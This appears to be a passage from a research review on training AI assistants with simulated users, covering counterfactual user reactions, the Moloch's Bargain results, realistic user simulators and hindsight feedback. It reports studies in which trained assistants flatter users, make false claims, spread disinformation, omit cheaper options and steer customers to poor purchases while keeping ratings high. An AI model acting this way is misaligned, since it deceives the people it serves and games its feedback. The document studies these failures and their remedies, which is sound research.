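In the advice situation, replacing the real user's reactions with counterfactual ones should help. The assistant's first reply can persuade a user to try gambling, which the user enjoys and so rates the next reply more highly. If the rating came instead from a user who had heard neutral advice and decided against gambling, persuading the real user to gamble would not raise the rating of the next reply.

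But in the therapy and political situations, the user rates the assistant's only reply, so nothing the assistant said earlier could have influenced them. The user wanted encouragement or agreement from the start, so the counterfactual reaction matches the real one and rewards the same behaviour. The false booking confirmation also misleads the user within the reply being rated. An uninfluenced user can't see the error either, and would probably be just as pleased.

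El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, later found a similar problem with single messages. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between pairs of them. Training on the winning messages increased harmful content in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. For example, the share of the Qwen model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was disinformation in the Llama model's posts, where the share fell from 7.8% to at most 6.6%. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

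The simulated buyers preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's 55.9% of the time, close to the 56.2% found in a test with real people. Even a simulation that accurately predicts buyers' choices can reward false claims, because buyers often cannot tell that a claim is false. But misrepresentation in this model's pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than false claims.

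Another approach puts the listener's beliefs directly into the reward. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a measure of deception called belief misalignment, and training on it substantially reduced deception. The approach suits factual questions, such as whether a booking succeeded, but not questions of political opinion, which have no agreed right answer.

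### Training with more realistic users

A simulated user can also harm training through the messages it writes. In May 2026, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compared assistants that started from the same 14-billion-parameter model and differed only in the simulated users used to train them. Some simulated users were ordinary assistant models prompted to play a user, and others came from a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, like UserLM-8b.

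Two other language models, with access to the user's goal, supplied the reward by scoring the assistant's work in each finished conversation. The experiment therefore tests whether simulated users write messages that are useful for training, not whether their approval makes a good reward.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one each time. The researchers also used WildBench, a test that draws on real conversations and uses language models to check replies against a list of requirements.

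| Simulated user during training | Wins over the starting model, judged by people | Wins over the starting model on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 51% | 55% |
| Role-playing model, real first message | – | 60% |
| Role-playing model with a persona | – | 61% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | 58% | 68% |

Among people, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user did no better than the starting model, within a margin of error of about four points. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the role-playing user in 57% of direct comparisons.

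A larger model did not make the role-playing users much more useful. Moving the persona version to a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised the WildBench win rate only from 61% to 63%, which could be chance. Enlarging the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised it from 68% to 75%. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates people more closely.

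They also tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. With the basic role-playing user, the assistant trained on that user scored 88.5 out of 100 and the one trained on the fine-tuned user scored 88.7. With the fine-tuned user, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5. With a third simulator, fine-tuned on conversations from a different period and with different assistants, they were 73.0 and 82.8. A developer who tested both assistants only with the role-playing user would have thought them equally good. Reserving one simulator for tests is therefore an easy way to catch some of the simulator errors that training exploits, provided the simulators don't share them.

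These results favour realistic simulated users, but the experiment did not measure flattery or manipulation. If a developer used the fine-tuned user's approval as the reward, leakage could increase because that user matches the logs more closely.

The researchers warn that a simulator must stay realistic as training changes the assistant, and they suggest retraining the simulator along the way. This would help the simulator handle unfamiliar replies. But if the new data came from users whom the assistant had learned to flatter, the simulator would learn to imitate their deference too.

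### Judging with hindsight

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct users' judgments by showing them the consequences of their decisions. After a conversation, a simulated user decides what to do, such as which television to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, and the user judges the assistant only after seeing it.

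The reasoning compares two ways of valuing a conversation:

immediate value = Σ_s P(s | user's beliefs) · U(s)

hindsight value = Σ_s P(s | outcome model) · U(s)

Here, s is a possible state of the world, such as one where the television has the resolution the user needs, and U(s) is how well the user's decision turns out in that state. An assistant can raise the immediate value by making the user too optimistic. This doesn't raise the hindsight value as long as the model that simulates outcomes isn't given the assistant's claims, but helping the user make a better decision still can.

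Liang and colleagues trained small models as shopping assistants. Each shop had three products, and only the assistant could see their features. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer required. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1. Buying nothing scored 0.

Training one model on immediate judgments raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase score fell to −0.71. Training it on hindsight judgments instead gave a satisfaction score of 0.41 and a purchase score of 0.18. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes, the purchase score was still 0.12, so the method did not depend on a very strong outcome model.

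Then, in a test of two trained assistants, 200 people played customers in ten shopping scenarios. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought learned whether the product met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
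| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the assistants apart at first, even though one led them to much worse purchases. In a separate check, the simulated customers preferred the same shop as most people in all ten scenarios, and their actions matched people's 95% of the time. Immediate judgments therefore seem to fail mainly because of what customers do not yet know, and less because of bad simulation. Participants were not spending their own money, though, and chose from a short list of questions with prepared answers.

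Another limit of hindsight is that customers learn only about the product they bought. In one example, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks that a customer required, one for $950 and one for $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The customer had no reason to complain, because the dishwasher met the requirement and they didn't know about the cheaper one.

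### Better informed or uninfluenced

A user with hindsight knows more than the real user did but may still be under the assistant's influence, whereas an uninfluenced user has no extra knowledge. The difference matters most in three cases.

| | Uninfluenced user | User with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| The reply contains a false claim that the user can't yet check | May approve | Objects if the outcome exposes it |
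| Earlier flattery has made the real user deferential | Judges without that deference | May still make excuses for the assistant |
| The assistant has changed what the user wants | Judges by the wishes they would otherwise have had | May be pleased to get what they now want |

Someone judging with hindsight would see that the booking confirmation was false, while an uninfluenced user might accept it. But Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who comes to want conspiracy theories only after being exposed to them. If an assistant exposed him to some and then kept supplying more, he might conclude in hindsight only that he was getting what he wanted. Liang and colleagues did not test such cases, since their customers' requirements stayed the same.

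Hindsight feedback can also reward an assistant for teaching a user to spot a bad business plan, but a path-specific objective does not.

A developer could combine the methods by taking a simulated user through a neutral opening, then showing them the real reply and its consequences. This might give a better reward, but it would no longer estimate the counterfactual reaction, because the real user would have judged the reply without knowing its consequences.

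### Path-specific training so far

Farquhar et al. and Sahbane et al. trained agents on path-specific objectives in small simulated worlds, where a program can calculate what would have happened by default.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* comes closer to what a conversational assistant would need. It trains a small language model on ratings from simulated users and compares this with training on an outside judge's ratings. But the simulated users rate the assistant during their own conversation with it, so the assistant can influence their ratings.

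None of the language-model experiments described above took a simulated user through a baseline conversation, showed that user the real reply and used the reaction as the reward. Williams and colleagues mention path-specific objectives among the proposed remedies for manipulation, but consider it unclear whether any of these remedies would be enough without unrealistic assumptions.
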